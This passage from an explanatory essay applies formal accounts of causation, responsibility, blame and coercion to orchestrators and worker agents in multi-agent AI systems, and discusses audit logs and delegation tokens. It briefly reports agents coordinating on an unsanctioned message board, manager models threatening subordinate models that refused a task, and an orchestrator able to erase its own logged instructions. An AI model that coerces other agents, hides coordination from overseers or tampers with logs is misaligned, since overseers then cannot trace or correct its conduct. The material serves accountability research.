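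The log also has to be safe from the agents it might incriminate, because an orchestrator that can edit the log can remove its own instruction. Designers can link the entries mathematically, so that changing one breaks the links after it. They can also add digital signatures that outsiders can check. A signature added after an accident cannot show that nobody had changed the log before then.

These protections can add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool that members of their team developed, checked tool calls and wrote signed, linked entries with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls. But Aegis recorded which agent made each call more reliably than it recorded the chain of delegation behind the call. Nian and colleagues list recording the full chain across different agent systems as an open problem.

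Sometimes the log is gone and only the agents' final text remains. Some of the same researchers developed a way to hide statistical signals in each agent's writing, so that an investigator with the right key can estimate which agent wrote which part. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned about 82 to 87% of the tokens, the small pieces of text models produce, to the right agent. But it can't show which agents communicated with one another, so it might identify the worker that wrote a harmful paragraph without showing who told it to.

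### Permission to act and direction to act

Authenticated delegation gives an agent a digital credential that lets others check what the agent may do and on whose behalf. Nian and colleagues describe the credential in South and colleagues' (2025) version as a signed token with machine-readable rules. This would stop a stranger from posing as the orchestrator, but it covers only the moment of authorisation.

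A judging agent needs to know which orders were given, as well as who could give them. Suppose a worker holds a token that allows it to delete accounts on the orchestrator's behalf for a week, and on Tuesday it deletes the wrong one. The token is valid whether the orchestrator chose that account or the worker misread the instruction, so it doesn't show which of them made the mistake. Similarly, the lieutenant's rank proves that he could give the sergeant orders, but not that he gave a particular order.

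An agent can also give orders without permission. If one worker sends another the message "Delete account 4417, urgent" and the second worker obeys, a search of valid tokens would miss the sender's part in the deletion. The lack of permission also affects the second worker's blame, because under Mao and Gratch's rules a message from an equal creates no obligation. The second worker could have refused, so it has a weaker excuse than if the orchestrator had sent the message. A judging agent therefore needs both the token, which shows whether the worker had to obey, and the message, which shows who gave the order.

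### Authority that is on no chart

Both the plan and the token depend on someone deciding in advance who may direct whom. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems in which several organisations share agreed rules, and open environments with no central governing authority. A single organisation can draw a complete chart of who may direct whom, but nobody can draw one for an open environment.

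Agents run by a single organisation can still coordinate outside its official structure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes OpenAI agents coordinating on a shared, unsanctioned message board during the July incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No official chart could show who, if anyone, had authority on such a board, so a judging agent would have to look for it in the messages and in what the agents did after reading them.

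Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the single chain with a network when several agents produce an outcome together. The network has a link from one agent to another wherever the first's output influenced what the second did. This can represent a message board, but influence doesn't imply authority, since agents may follow a colleague's suggestions simply because they are good.

An agent's replies can show whether it treats a sender as someone it has to obey, regardless of the sender's place on the organization chart. One sign is that the agent proposes an alternative, receives the same instruction again and complies without being given a new reason. A single exchange like this is weak evidence, because the agent may have changed its mind. If it happens repeatedly with the same sender, and the agent ignores similar messages from others, the judging agent has good grounds for adding that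 sender to the plan as an authority. This requires a log that includes the agent's objections as well as the final instruction and the resulting action.

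## Testing whether the order caused the outcome

A log may show that the lieutenant ordered two squads forward, but the sergeant might have sent them anyway. To find out whether the order mattered, a judging agent has to work out what would have happened without it.

A *structural causal model* lets a program do this. It has a variable for each event and an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of the events that bring it about. Mao and Gratch use the example of a two-man firing squad, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On their captain's order, both riflemen shoot accurately at the same moment, and the prisoner dies. With 1 for "happened" and 0 for "did not happen", the equations are:

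- C = U (the captain gives the order if the background circumstances, U, lead him to)
- R1 = C (rifleman 1 shoots if the captain gives the order)
- R2 = C (rifleman 2 does the same)
- D = R1 or R2 (the prisoner dies if at least one of them shoots)

To test the captain's order, the judging agent replaces the first equation with C = 0 and recalculates the rest. Neither rifleman shoots and the prisoner lives, so the death *counterfactually depends* on the order, meaning that the prisoner would not have died without it.

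Replacing the second equation with R1 = 0 instead does not save the prisoner, because the captain still gives the order and rifleman 2 still shoots. The prisoner also dies if only rifleman 2 holds his fire. This simple test therefore identifies the captain as a cause, which the last-actor rule fails to do, but it does not identify either rifleman as a cause, even though both shot the prisoner.

### Degrees of responsibility

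Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid that result by asking how close the outcome came to depending on each act. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that someone would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. The *degree of responsibility* is then 1/(k + 1), or 0 if the act was not a cause at all. (Further conditions stop irrelevant events from counting as causes.)

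For the captain, k = 0, because the death already depends on his order. His degree is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. For rifleman 1, k = 1, because one fact has to change. If rifleman 2 had not fired, the death would have depended on rifleman 1. His degree is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and so is rifleman 2's.

Chockler and Halpern use an election as an example. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of her voters has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result by switching. If she wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Chockler (2016) says in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* that the measure matches how people allocate responsibility at a qualitative level.

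Suppose two captains give the same order at once, and each rifleman will obey either. R1 and R2 both become "C1 or C2". Removing one captain's order changes nothing, because the other order is enough. One other fact has to change before either order matters, so each captain's score falls to 1/2, while the riflemen's scores stay at 1/2. If penalties were proportional to this score, a captain could halve his own by getting a colleague to give the same order.

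The total of these degrees varies with the chain. It is 2 for the single captain and his two riflemen, and higher for a longer chain. When the lieutenant tells the sergeant, the sergeant tells Lopez, and nobody else would have stepped in, the split depends on all three, so each has a degree of 1. The measure identifies the lieutenant at the top of the chain but doesn't distinguish him from Lopez at the bottom.

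Often, if one agent had refused to pass on an order, somebody else would have stepped in. If the sergeant had refused, the lieutenant might have given Lopez the order directly, so the sergeant could say that his refusal would have made no difference. Halpern's definition of cause deals with this excuse by holding some facts as they actually were. Here, the lieutenant did not give Lopez the order directly. With that fact held fixed, the split would not have happened if the sergeant had refused, so passing on the order was a cause of it.

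The sergeant's degree of responsibility depends on the version of the formula. The original counts only the facts that someone has to change, and here there are none, so his degree is 1. *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a later version that also counts facts that someone has to hold fixed, which gives him 1/2. With ten possible replacements, each waiting for the one before him to refuse, the later version gives the sergeant 1/11. The lieutenant's degree is 1 in every case.

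The later version's number changes in the same direction as people's judgments. Wu and Gerstenberg (2023), in *If not me, then who?*, found that people hold someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. But the number depends on which variables the modeller chooses. If a single variable stands for "one of the ten replacements does it", the sergeant's number is 1/2 again.

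### What each person knew

A commander can cause a death without having any reason to expect one. Chockler and Halpern therefore define *degree of blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew. To calculate it, the judging agent takes each situation the acting agent thought possible before acting, multiplies the probability of that situation by the degree of responsibility the act would have in it, and adds the results.

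Their example, from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the rest hold blanks, but none of the marksmen knows which is which. They all shoot, and the prisoner dies. The man with the live rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each of them thought there was a 1 in 10 chance that his rifle was live, so each has a degree of blame of

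1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 0 = 1/10

Chockler and Halpern's firing squad has no commander, but we can add one. Suppose he knows that one of the ten rifles is live, but not which one, and that everyone will obey him. Whichever rifle is live, the prisoner dies only if the commander gives the order, so his degree of responsibility is 1 in each of the ten possible situations. His degree of blame is therefore 10 × (1/10 × 1) = 1. If he had believed that all ten rifles held blanks, his blame would be 0, although his order would have been just as much a cause of the death.

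This also changes the verdict on the two captains. If neither knew about the other, each expected his own order to be decisive, so each has a degree of blame of 1. If they planned it together, each knew that the other's order would be enough, so each has a degree of blame of 1/2. The formula is more lenient towards captains who conspire, which is hard to defend.

A judging agent also has to decide which beliefs to use when it assigns blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 if the agent uses what he actually believed. A lawyer might argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked. If the agent uses what the doctor should have known, his blame is high. The same choice arises with a commander who discourages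 bad news. If the agent uses only his actual beliefs, he can keep his blame low by making sure that nobody warns him.

The lieutenant has no such defence. Suppose he first thought sending two squads had a 20% chance of leaving the troop too weak, and the sergeant's warning raised his estimate to 90%. If his order would be decisive whenever the harm occurred, his degree of blame is 0.2 for the first order and 0.9 for the second.

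### Getting the equations from a plan

Mao and Gratch object that causal equations are hard to obtain because they have no direct counterpart in computer systems. Alechina and colleagues partly answer this by deriving the equations from a *team plan*. The plan lists the tasks, the agent who does each one, their required order, and the conditions each task requires and produces.

In one example, one agent lays cables for traffic signals and another surfaces the road over them. If the first agent skips the cables and the second surfaces the road, the missing cables caused the failure, and the first agent's degree of responsibility is 1. If both skip their tasks, each agent's degree is 1/2, because the plan would still have failed if only one of them had done its task. The method can also distinguish an agent that didn't do its task from one that couldn't because an earlier agent had failed.

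Calculating degrees of responsibility in a large causal model can take too long to be practical. But if only one combination of earlier tasks can meet each task's requirements, the time grows much more slowly with the size of the plan. A program could then calculate responsibility while the agents are still working and use the result to reassign tasks.

The method is less useful for judging orders, because Alechina and colleagues assume that the agents want the plan to succeed and have agreed to their tasks. The plan lists who does each task but not who assigned it. By their definition, a team plan must also achieve its goal if everyone carries it out. If a commander has the road surfaced before the cables are laid, the cables can no longer go underneath, however well everyone works. His instructions therefore do not count as a team plan, and the method cannot represent his mistake. To blame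 him, someone would have to add his orders to the model as separate events.

### Sharing one total

Some decisions, such as how to divide a fine, need shares that add up to a fixed amount. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) calculates these shares using the *Shapley value*, a game theory method for dividing a joint gain or cost.

Applied to blame, it works like this. Imagine that the agents join a group one at a time. At each step, the judging agent notes how much the newcomer adds to the group's ability to prevent the outcome. An agent's share is the average of what it adds over all possible orders of joining. If v(S) is the blame that a group S would deserve as a whole, and there are M agents, then agent j's share is the sum, over every group S that includes j, of

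(|S| − 1)! (M − |S|)! / M! × [v(S) − v(S without j)]

where |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the probability that j joins at exactly the point where it completes S.

Suppose a harm requires both a commander's order and one subordinate's compliance and, for now, that either could hold back without giving anything up. Whoever joins first can already prevent the harm, and the other adds nothing. Each is first half the time, so each gets 1/2 of the blame.

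If the harm requires all n subordinates as well as the commander, any one of these n + 1 people could have prevented it. Again, the first to join takes the whole amount, so the commander's share is his chance of being first, 1/(n + 1).

If each of the n subordinates could do the harm alone, the commander could still prevent it by saying nothing, but the subordinates could prevent it only if all of them refused. The commander adds nothing only when he joins last, which has probability 1/(n + 1), so his share is n/(n + 1). For the two-man firing squad, the captain gets 2/3 and each rifleman gets 1/6.

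A commander of ten subordinates gets about 9% of the blame if he needs all of them and about 91% if any one of them could do the job, though his authority is the same in both cases. A commander and his only subordinate get 1/2 each, as do two equals who must each turn a key to launch a missile. A commander could also reduce his share by dividing the job among more subordinates, all of them indispensable, without losing any authority.

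Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value as the only method that meets three requirements. The shares must add up to the group's total, changing the agents' names must not affect their blame, and an agent who contributes more to the blame of every group must not get a smaller share. For authority to affect the shares, a judging agent must therefore either drop a requirement or include the effects of authority in v(S), the blame of group S.

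*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) compares the Shapley value with other rules for assigning blame. The *marginal contribution* rule blames each agent for the improvement it could have made alone, with everyone else behaving as they did. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more blame than the improvement that group could have made. The *Banzhaf index* resembles the Shapley value but gives equal weight to every possible group of other agents. Applying these rules to a captain and two riflemen gives the following results.

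| Rule | Captain, if one shot is enough | Each rifleman, if one shot is enough | Captain, if both shots are needed | Each rifleman, if both shots are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 1 | 0 | Any split that adds up to 1 | Any split that adds up to 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

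None of these rules takes rank into account. Some also assign the wrong total amount of blame. For one death, marginal contribution assigns 3 units when both shots are needed, and the Banzhaf index assigns 1.25 when one shot is enough.

The Shapley value assigns the right total blame but can give agents bad incentives. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that it can increase an agent's blame when the agent changes its behaviour in a way that improves the result. In an invented example, a commander chooses a route, and his subordinate has to pack before learning which one. If the subordinate packs light, the mission earns 10 on the right route and 0 on the wrong one. If he packs for trouble, it earns 1 on either route.

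The commander chooses the wrong route. With two agents, the subordinate's Shapley blame is half of what he could have gained by packing differently, plus half of what the mission would still have lacked if the commander had chosen correctly. If the subordinate packed light, his blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If he packed for trouble, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 9 = 4.5. Packing for trouble improves the outcome by one point given the commander's mistake, but it makes the subordinate's blame nine times as large.

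Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a new rule that avoids this but assigns too little blame overall. They also want a judging agent never to blame another agent more just because it is unsure how the other agent behaves. This would protect a subordinate when the log has gaps, but also a commander who left those gaps.

### What it would have cost to do otherwise

Authority often matters because it makes refusal expensive. Halpern (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, written with Max Kleiman-Weiner, includes that expense in a measure called *degree of blameworthiness*. For an act and one alternative to it, the formula is

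δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the agent thought the outcome was with the act than with the alternative, or 0 if the agent thought it was no more likely. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent, or 0 if it would have cost no more. N is a number larger than any possible cost, and it controls how much the costs count. The judging agent calculates this for every alternative and takes the highest result.

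Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, so δ = 1. But the extra cost is so high that the formula can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

In the example of the commander and his one necessary subordinate, suppose N is 10, the subordinate's cost of refusing is 8, and the commander's cost of withholding the order is 0. If each was certain that his own choice would determine the outcome, the commander's blameworthiness is 1 × (10 − 0)/10 = 1 and the subordinate's is 1 × (10 − 8)/10 = 0.2.

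Friedenberg and Halpern extend the formula to groups, so the Shapley value can take these costs into account. The commander alone has a value of 1 and the subordinate alone has 0.2. The pair has 1, since they prevent the harm at the lowest cost if the commander says nothing. The commander adds 1 if he joins first and 0.8 if he joins second, so his share is the average, 0.9. The subordinate adds 0.2 if he joins first and nothing if he joins second, so his share is 0.1. When the calculation left out the cost of refusing, each had a share of 1/2.

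This is a big improvement, but the result depends heavily on N. If N is 100, the same threat leaves the subordinate with a value of 0.92 and a share of 0.46. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective. A judging agent that used the formula would have to justify its choice of N, and reasonable people could easily disagree about it.

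The group version also solves a problem with the two riflemen. Each knows that the other will shoot, so δ = 0 for each of them, and neither is blameworthy under the individual formula. Friedenberg and Halpern describe the same problem with 100 fishermen at a lake, where all the fish will die if at least 10 of them overfish. Each fisherman expects at least 10 others to overfish, so he overfishes too. Each one's individual blameworthiness is close to 0, even though together they killed all the fish.

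How much blame the group deserves depends on what the fishermen could have arranged together, and how hard or risky that would have been. They deserve little as a group if no two of them spoke the same language, but a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines for overfishing. Riflemen who can talk to each other could agree to refuse, but an army may treat that as mutiny and punish it more severely than two separate refusals. Software workers that can't exchange messages are more like the fishermen without a common language.

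Costs also affect how blame is divided within a group. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, a committee of seven fails to pass a bill. Lowering the cost to one member of changing her "no" vote from 2,000 to 500 raises her blameworthiness from about 0.073 to 0.120, while the group's total stays at about 0.390. Their definition allows only one action per agent, so it doesn't cover the lieutenant giving an order, hearing an objection and giving the order again. They leave such sequences to later work.

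### When nobody could have guaranteed a better result

The methods so far determine what would have happened, or probably would have happened, if someone had acted differently. A stricter test is whether an agent could have *guaranteed* a different result whatever the others did. Shi (2023), in *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, calls such an agent *counterfactually responsible*.

Shi's example is the case of Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced to 100 years in prison for murder. In 2014 his lawyer asked for clemency. Under the procedure at the time, a state Board could deny the request or recommend clemency, and the Governor could grant clemency only after the Board recommended it.

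Suppose the Board recommends clemency and the Governor refuses it. The Governor is counterfactually responsible for leaving Beach in prison because he could have released him, while the Board is not, because it could not guarantee his release. But if the Board had denied the request, the Governor would have had no decision to make and so would not have been responsible. The Board is therefore counterfactually responsible for the Governor's responsibility. Shi calls this *higher-order responsibility*.

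If the Board denies the request, neither agent is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison. Shi covers this case with another kind of responsibility, *seeing to it*. An agent sees to an outcome if it could guarantee that outcome from the start, kept that ability throughout, and removed the last chance of anything else. The Board met all three conditions. Shi proves that if there are only two agents and the outcome was avoidable, at least one of them is responsible in one of these two ways.

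Adding a third agent can create a *responsibility gap*, in which something avoidable happens and nobody is responsible for it. In December 2014 a bill in the Montana legislature proposed letting the Governor grant clemency without the Board. Suppose the Legislature rejects the bill and the Board then denies clemency, so the Governor never gets to decide. The Board could not have guaranteed at the start that Beach would stay in prison, because the Legislature might have bypassed it. Neither the Legislature nor the Board could have guaranteed his release, because the Governor might have refused.

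The Legislature could have closed the gap by passing the bill, which would have left the Governor to answer for the result. It is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible. (In reality, the House of Representatives approved the bill in January 2015, and the Governor granted clemency that November.)

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example closer to ordinary management, in which a conference receives a paper that nobody reviews. If the programme chair assigned no reviewer, the chair is responsible for the fact that nobody is answerable for the missing review. Assigning a reviewer would not have guaranteed a review, but it would have made that reviewer responsible for the lack of one. An orchestrator that never asks any worker to check a deletion is in the chair's position. A search for harmful orders would miss its fault, which was failing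 to give an order.

Gaps can stack up, for instance if the chair falls ill and nobody appoints a replacement. Jiang and Naumov prove a limit on this. If n agents act once each, in turn, and each knows what the earlier ones did, someone is always responsible at level n or below. But finding how many levels a particular system needs can be computationally very hard.

Higher-order responsibility does little to distinguish a commander's responsibility from a subordinate's when the order is explicit. If harm requires both an order and obedience, either person could have ensured that no harm occurred, which would also have kept the other from being responsible for it. The idea is more useful for assessing commanders who arrange the work so that nobody is responsible for the harm.

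### Influence without touching anything

A commander usually affects an outcome only by changing what somebody else does. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg modelled a similar kind of influence with a simple animated game in *A computational model of responsibility judgments from counterfactual simulations and intention inferences*. A red player has 10 steps to reach a star. A blue player, which can push or pull boxes, tries to help or hinder the red player. In some versions, the red player watches the blue player, guesses its intentions and plans around them.

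In one scene, the blue player walks up to a box as if to move it out of the way. The red player heads for the path this would open. The blue player then leaves the box where it is, so the red player has to turn back and runs out of time. The blue player has changed nothing physical, so a judging agent that looked only at moved boxes would find no sign of its influence.

Their model combines two estimates. It simulates the game 1,000 times without the blue player to see how often the red player would have succeeded, and it infers from the blue player's moves whether that player meant to help or hinder. In the experiment that included this scene, people's own judgments on these two points, combined, correlated with their responsibility ratings at 0.95. The correlation was 0.81 for the counterfactual judgments alone and 0.87 for the intention judgments alone.

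The results for signalling were mixed. In the scene with the box, many participants said the blue player had tricked the red one, and they held it more responsible. In another scene, where the blue player moved nothing, most blamed the red player for doubting its route and hardly mentioned the blue one. Participants were unsure in both scenes whether the red player would have succeeded alone, but they saw the intention to deceive more clearly in the first. Wu and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work.

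An order is easier to recognise than a feint because the commander states what he wants. But the red player was free to ignore the blue player's signals, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge someone who had to obey.

### One equation for willing and unwilling subordinates

Under the equation R1 = C, rifleman 1 shoots if the captain orders it. This holds both for a man who would face execution for refusing and for a man who wanted to shoot the prisoner and was only waiting for the order. Both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, and if they knew the same things, they have the same degree of blame.

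Mao and Gratch make this objection to Chockler and Halpern's definitions, which cover what an agent knew but not its intentions or its freedom to choose. Chockler and Halpern say they deliberately left out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgments need both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula can include the pressure on the subordinate in the cost of refusing, but someone has to supply a value for that cost. The causal model can trace the death to the captain without showing whether the rifleman was free to refuse.

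## Working out how much choice the order left, and following it up the chain

A rifleman who has to shoot may still be free to choose not to kill the prisoner. In one of the firing-squad stories that Mao and Gratch wrote for their experiments, the commander makes the marksmen shoot, but each can load live bullets or blanks, and the prisoner goes free if he survives.

*Act coercion* means that a subordinate performs an act he didn't freely choose. *Outcome coercion* means that the order also left him no way to avoid the result. Only outcome coercion moves the blame to the commander. A judging agent looks for act coercion mainly in what people said, and for outcome coercion in the plan.

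### What the subordinate's answer shows

The judging agent has to infer from the sergeant's replies whether he was willing. If an agent agrees to something that nobody obliged it to do, Mao and Gratch infer that it intends to do it (rule D7). They infer the same if the agent already wanted to do it, whether or not it had an obligation (D8). Two further rules deal with subordinates who accept an obligation without having shown any wish to do the act:

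- **D9:** The subordinate has an obligation, has given no earlier sign of intending the act, and accepts. This is evidence of coercion.
- **D10:** The subordinate has an obligation, has given an earlier sign of *not* intending the act, and accepts. This is clear evidence of coercion.

Lopez, who said only "Yes, sir," falls under D9. The sergeant falls under D10 because his proposal to send one squad showed that he didn't intend to send two (D14). A flat refusal would have shown the same thing (D11).

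In their 2003 version, Mao and Gratch did not yet check whether a subordinate was willing. They treated his acceptance of what a superior wanted as evidence of coercion, and he could accept simply by doing it. A sergeant who had asked to send two squads would have counted as coerced once the lieutenant agreed and gave the order.

In the 2012 model, a coerced agent still intends the act (C26). Someone who hands his wallet to a robber decides to do so to stay alive, but he doesn't want to be poorer. The rules that infer an intended result from an intended act therefore apply only when the act was voluntary.

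### What the plan shows

If a commander coerces a subordinate into a basic action, such as moving two squads, he also coerces the subordinate into all of its effects (C12). For example, Lopez can't send half the troop away and keep the troop together.

If the plan contains only one way to do a larger action, the subordinate has no choice about the steps (C13) or their effects (C14). If it contains several ways, he can choose between them (C15). The commander has then coerced only the effects that all the options share (C16), and any effect that the subordinate could have avoided by choosing differently is his own doing (C17).

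A program can calculate this with sets. When there is one way to do an action, its definite effects are the union of the effects of its steps. When there are several ways, they are the intersection of the effects of the options. For "support unit 1-6", the options are sending one squad and sending two:

{1-6 supported, troop intact} ∩ {1-6 supported, troop split} = {1-6 supported}

An order to support unit 1-6 therefore coerces the support but leaves the split to whoever chooses the method. The program works upwards from the basic actions, so it can also find a choice several levels below the order.

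Some effects of an act depend on a further condition, as when shooting a prisoner kills him only if the bullets are live. If they were live before the order, the commander who coerced the shooting also coerced the death (C18). If the marksman loaded live bullets himself when he could have used blanks, the death wasn't coerced (C20). If a third person loaded the live bullets, that person helped to coerce the death (C21).

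### What each agent knew and intended

After the sergeant's warning, both he and the lieutenant count as knowing about the split (D1 and D2). When there is no warning, Mao and Gratch presume that the performer of an action and the authority over it both know its usual effects, unless there is evidence that they don't (C10 and C11). Their solution therefore presumes Lopez knows that his move will split the troop, although nobody in the dialogue tells him.

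Intention requires knowledge, because an agent can't use an act to bring about an effect without knowing that the act causes it (C9). But knowledge isn't enough to show intention, so Mao and Gratch look at the alternatives the agent turned down.

Both men knew that they could send one squad (D12 and D13), and the lieutenant turned this down by repeating his order (D17). The judging agent then compares the effects of the two options:

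- Sending one squad: {1-6 supported}
- Sending two squads: {1-6 supported, troop split}

Someone who freely chooses the option with the extra effects intends at least one of them (C5). Here the split is the only extra effect, so the lieutenant intended it. If he had agreed to send one squad instead, C4 would have implied that he didn't intend the split. When each option has effects that the other lacks, the evidence is weaker, because he may have been seeking an effect of the option he chose or avoiding an effect of the one he refused.

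When the judging agent knows the goal of a plan, it can infer that the agent intends the steps and effects that serve the goal (C6 and C7), but not the side effects (C8).

### The algorithm

Mao and Gratch combine these inferences in an algorithm that takes one outcome at a time:

1. Apply the dialogue rules to everything people said.
2. Apply the plan rules to everything they did.
3. Find the action that produced the outcome and name its performer as the *primary responsible agent*. Anyone else who made the action possible, for instance by meeting one of its requirements, is a secondary responsible agent.
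4. Check whether the authority over the action coerced the performer into the outcome. If so, name the authority as the primary responsible agent instead.
5. If there was outcome coercion, move up to the larger action that this one belongs to and repeat step 4. Stop when there is no outcome coercion or after checking the top of the plan.
6. Set the degree of responsibility. It is high if the primary agent intended the outcome, low if the evidence shows that he didn't, and medium if the evidence is unclear.

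The algorithm also identifies people who tried to produce the outcome and failed. A marksman who fires at the prisoner without knowing his rifle holds a blank can be blamed almost as much as the marksman who kills the prisoner.

In the army exercise, the virtual sergeant is the judging agent and the split is the outcome. Lopez moved the squads, so the sergeant names Lopez first.

| Loop | Action | Performer | Authority | Evidence of outcome coercion | Primary responsible agent afterwards |
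|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move two squads | Lopez | Sergeant | Lopez accepted without showing willingness (D9), and the move always splits the troop (C12) | Sergeant |
| 2 | Send two squads | Sergeant | Lieutenant | The sergeant accepted after objecting (D10), and the plan has only one way to send two squads (C14) | Lieutenant |
| 3 | Support unit 1-6 | Lieutenant | Lieutenant | None | Lieutenant |

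After the first loop, the sergeant holds himself responsible because he gave Lopez the order. The second loop clears him. The third finds no sign that anyone coerced the lieutenant, and nothing is above this action in the plan, so the search ends. According to C5, the lieutenant intended the split, so his degree of responsibility is high.

He seems clearly the right person to name, but the high degree is open to doubt because it depends on which effects are listed. Mao and Gratch's 2003 diagram of the plan also includes a secured route, presumably because one squad would have scouted ahead, but they left it out of the comparison. If somebody had cared about the route, each option would have had an effect that the other lacked, and C5 wouldn't have applied. The lieutenant might then have refused to send one squad because he saw no point in scouting.

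C8 could also give the opposite answer. If the lieutenant sent two squads in order to support unit 1-6, the split was an unintended side effect, and his degree of responsibility is low. Mao and Gratch reach this result in their story about the company chairman, who orders the harmful program over a harmless one only to make as much profit as he can. The algorithm assigns him a low degree of responsibility because the harm isn't part of his stated goal, but the people Mao and Gratch questioned blamed him heavily.

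So a commander could reduce his responsibility by announcing an innocent goal with every order. The 2003 version made this harder because it reserved low blame for people who hadn't foreseen the harm. In the later version, the chairman gets the same low degree of blame as a vice president in another story who started a program after an investigation found it harmless. It would be better to place foreseen side effects between intended harm and honest ignorance, as most people would.

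### When the lieutenant orders only "support the other unit"

Now suppose the lieutenant says, "Sergeant, support unit 1-6," and leaves the method to the sergeant. The sergeant says, "Yes, sir," and tells Lopez to send two squads. Lopez obeys, which splits the troop as before.

This requires one change to Mao and Gratch's plan, making the sergeant the performer of "support unit 1-6" instead of the lieutenant, because the sergeant now decides how to do it.

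As before, the first loop moves the blame to the sergeant, because Lopez accepted an order he could carry out in only one way. In the second loop, the judging agent asks whether the lieutenant coerced the sergeant into splitting the troop. By D9, the lieutenant did coerce the sergeant into supporting unit 1-6, but the sergeant could have done that with one squad. The split happens under only one of the two options, so by C17 it wasn't coerced. The search therefore stops, and the sergeant is responsible.

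If the sergeant knew that one squad would be enough and freely chose two, his degree is high by C5. If there is no evidence whether he considered one squad, his degree is medium.

But the algorithm gives the lieutenant the credit for the good outcome. Both options support unit 1-6, so by C16 he coerced that effect. The sergeant gets the blame for the split and no credit for the reinforcement. That might be reasonable on a single occasion, but a commander who always ordered results and left the methods to his subordinates would get the credit for every success, while they took the blame for the side effects.

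It also makes no difference to the algorithm's result whether the commander knew what his subordinate might choose. In another version of the company story, the vice president explains that the program can be run in a simple way, which will harm the environment, or a complex way, which won't. Both will make the same profit. The chairman tells her to start it "either way", and she picks the simple way. The algorithm assigns blame only to her, although the chairman knew about the danger and could have ruled it out with one more sentence. A fairer method would take into account whether a commander who left the choice open knew that one of the options was harmful, and how easily he could have forbidden it.

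The blame can still return to the lieutenant if the sergeant had no real choice. Suppose the road is too dangerous for a single squad to get through. Sending two squads is then the only workable option, so the lieutenant coerced the sergeant into sending two (C22), and into the split as well. If the road is safe but a captain has taken the vehicles a single squad would need, the captain is also a coercer (C25).

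The same thing can happen with software. An orchestrator might tell a worker agent to free up disk space, which the worker could do by archiving or deleting old files. If an administrator has removed the worker's access to the archive, it can only delete them, and both the orchestrator and the administrator are to blame for the lost files. Mao and Gratch's software couldn't have produced that result because they never implemented C22 to C25, the rules for blocked alternatives.

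### When every subordinate says yes

D9 is convenient because most subordinates say very little, but it lets a plain "Yes, sir" excuse almost anything. Although Mao and Gratch describe D9 as weaker evidence than D10, the algorithm treats coercion as either present or absent, so Lopez's "Yes, sir" clears him as completely as open protest clears the sergeant.

Some of Mao and Gratch's own participants disagreed. When a vice president said only "Ok" to an order she knew would cause harm, 8 of 30 people said the chairman hadn't coerced her. Four of them pointed to her "Ok", apparently because they expected her to argue first.

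The problem is worse for a software agent built to comply. It accepts every order from its orchestrator and rarely shows any wish of its own beforehand, so D9 applies every time. The method then blames whoever gave the most specific order and automatically excuses the worker, even if the worker had information that should have stopped it. In the example of the deleted account, D9 would excuse a worker that saw the account was in daily use and deleted it anyway.

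Small differences in wording could also reverse the verdict. If a worker opens a conversation with "I'm eager to help with anything you need," a judging agent might take this literally and record the worker as willing. D9 would then no longer apply, and the worker would get all the blame because of a greeting its developers chose. The judging agent should count only signs that the worker was willing to do the particular act, such as proposing the deletion before anyone ordered it.

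Software agents sometimes refuse orders, though. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a LessWrong post, describes a test in which a subordinate model refuses a task and a manager model has to respond. Anthropic's models didn't threaten the subordinate, but all the models from other developers did. Those models also used much more coercion when the prompt described a manager and a subordinate than when it described two equals. The manager framing made the models more aware that they were being tested, so they might behave differently in ordinary use. Still, if a subordinate refuses and then complies after a threat, the judging agent has the clear evidence that D10 requires.

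### One name at the end

At each loop, the algorithm replaces the primary agent. By the end, the output names only the lieutenant as responsible for the split and no longer shows that Lopez and the sergeant took part. Mao and Gratch acknowledged in 2003 that their model assumed one agent had sole responsibility. The later version added secondary agents, but these are people who helped with the action, for instance by meeting its requirements. Mao and Gratch's solution to the army dialogue doesn't list any.

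Mao and Gratch found that their participants tended to blame more than one person. In the story where the vice president chose the harmful option, they blamed both her and the chairman.

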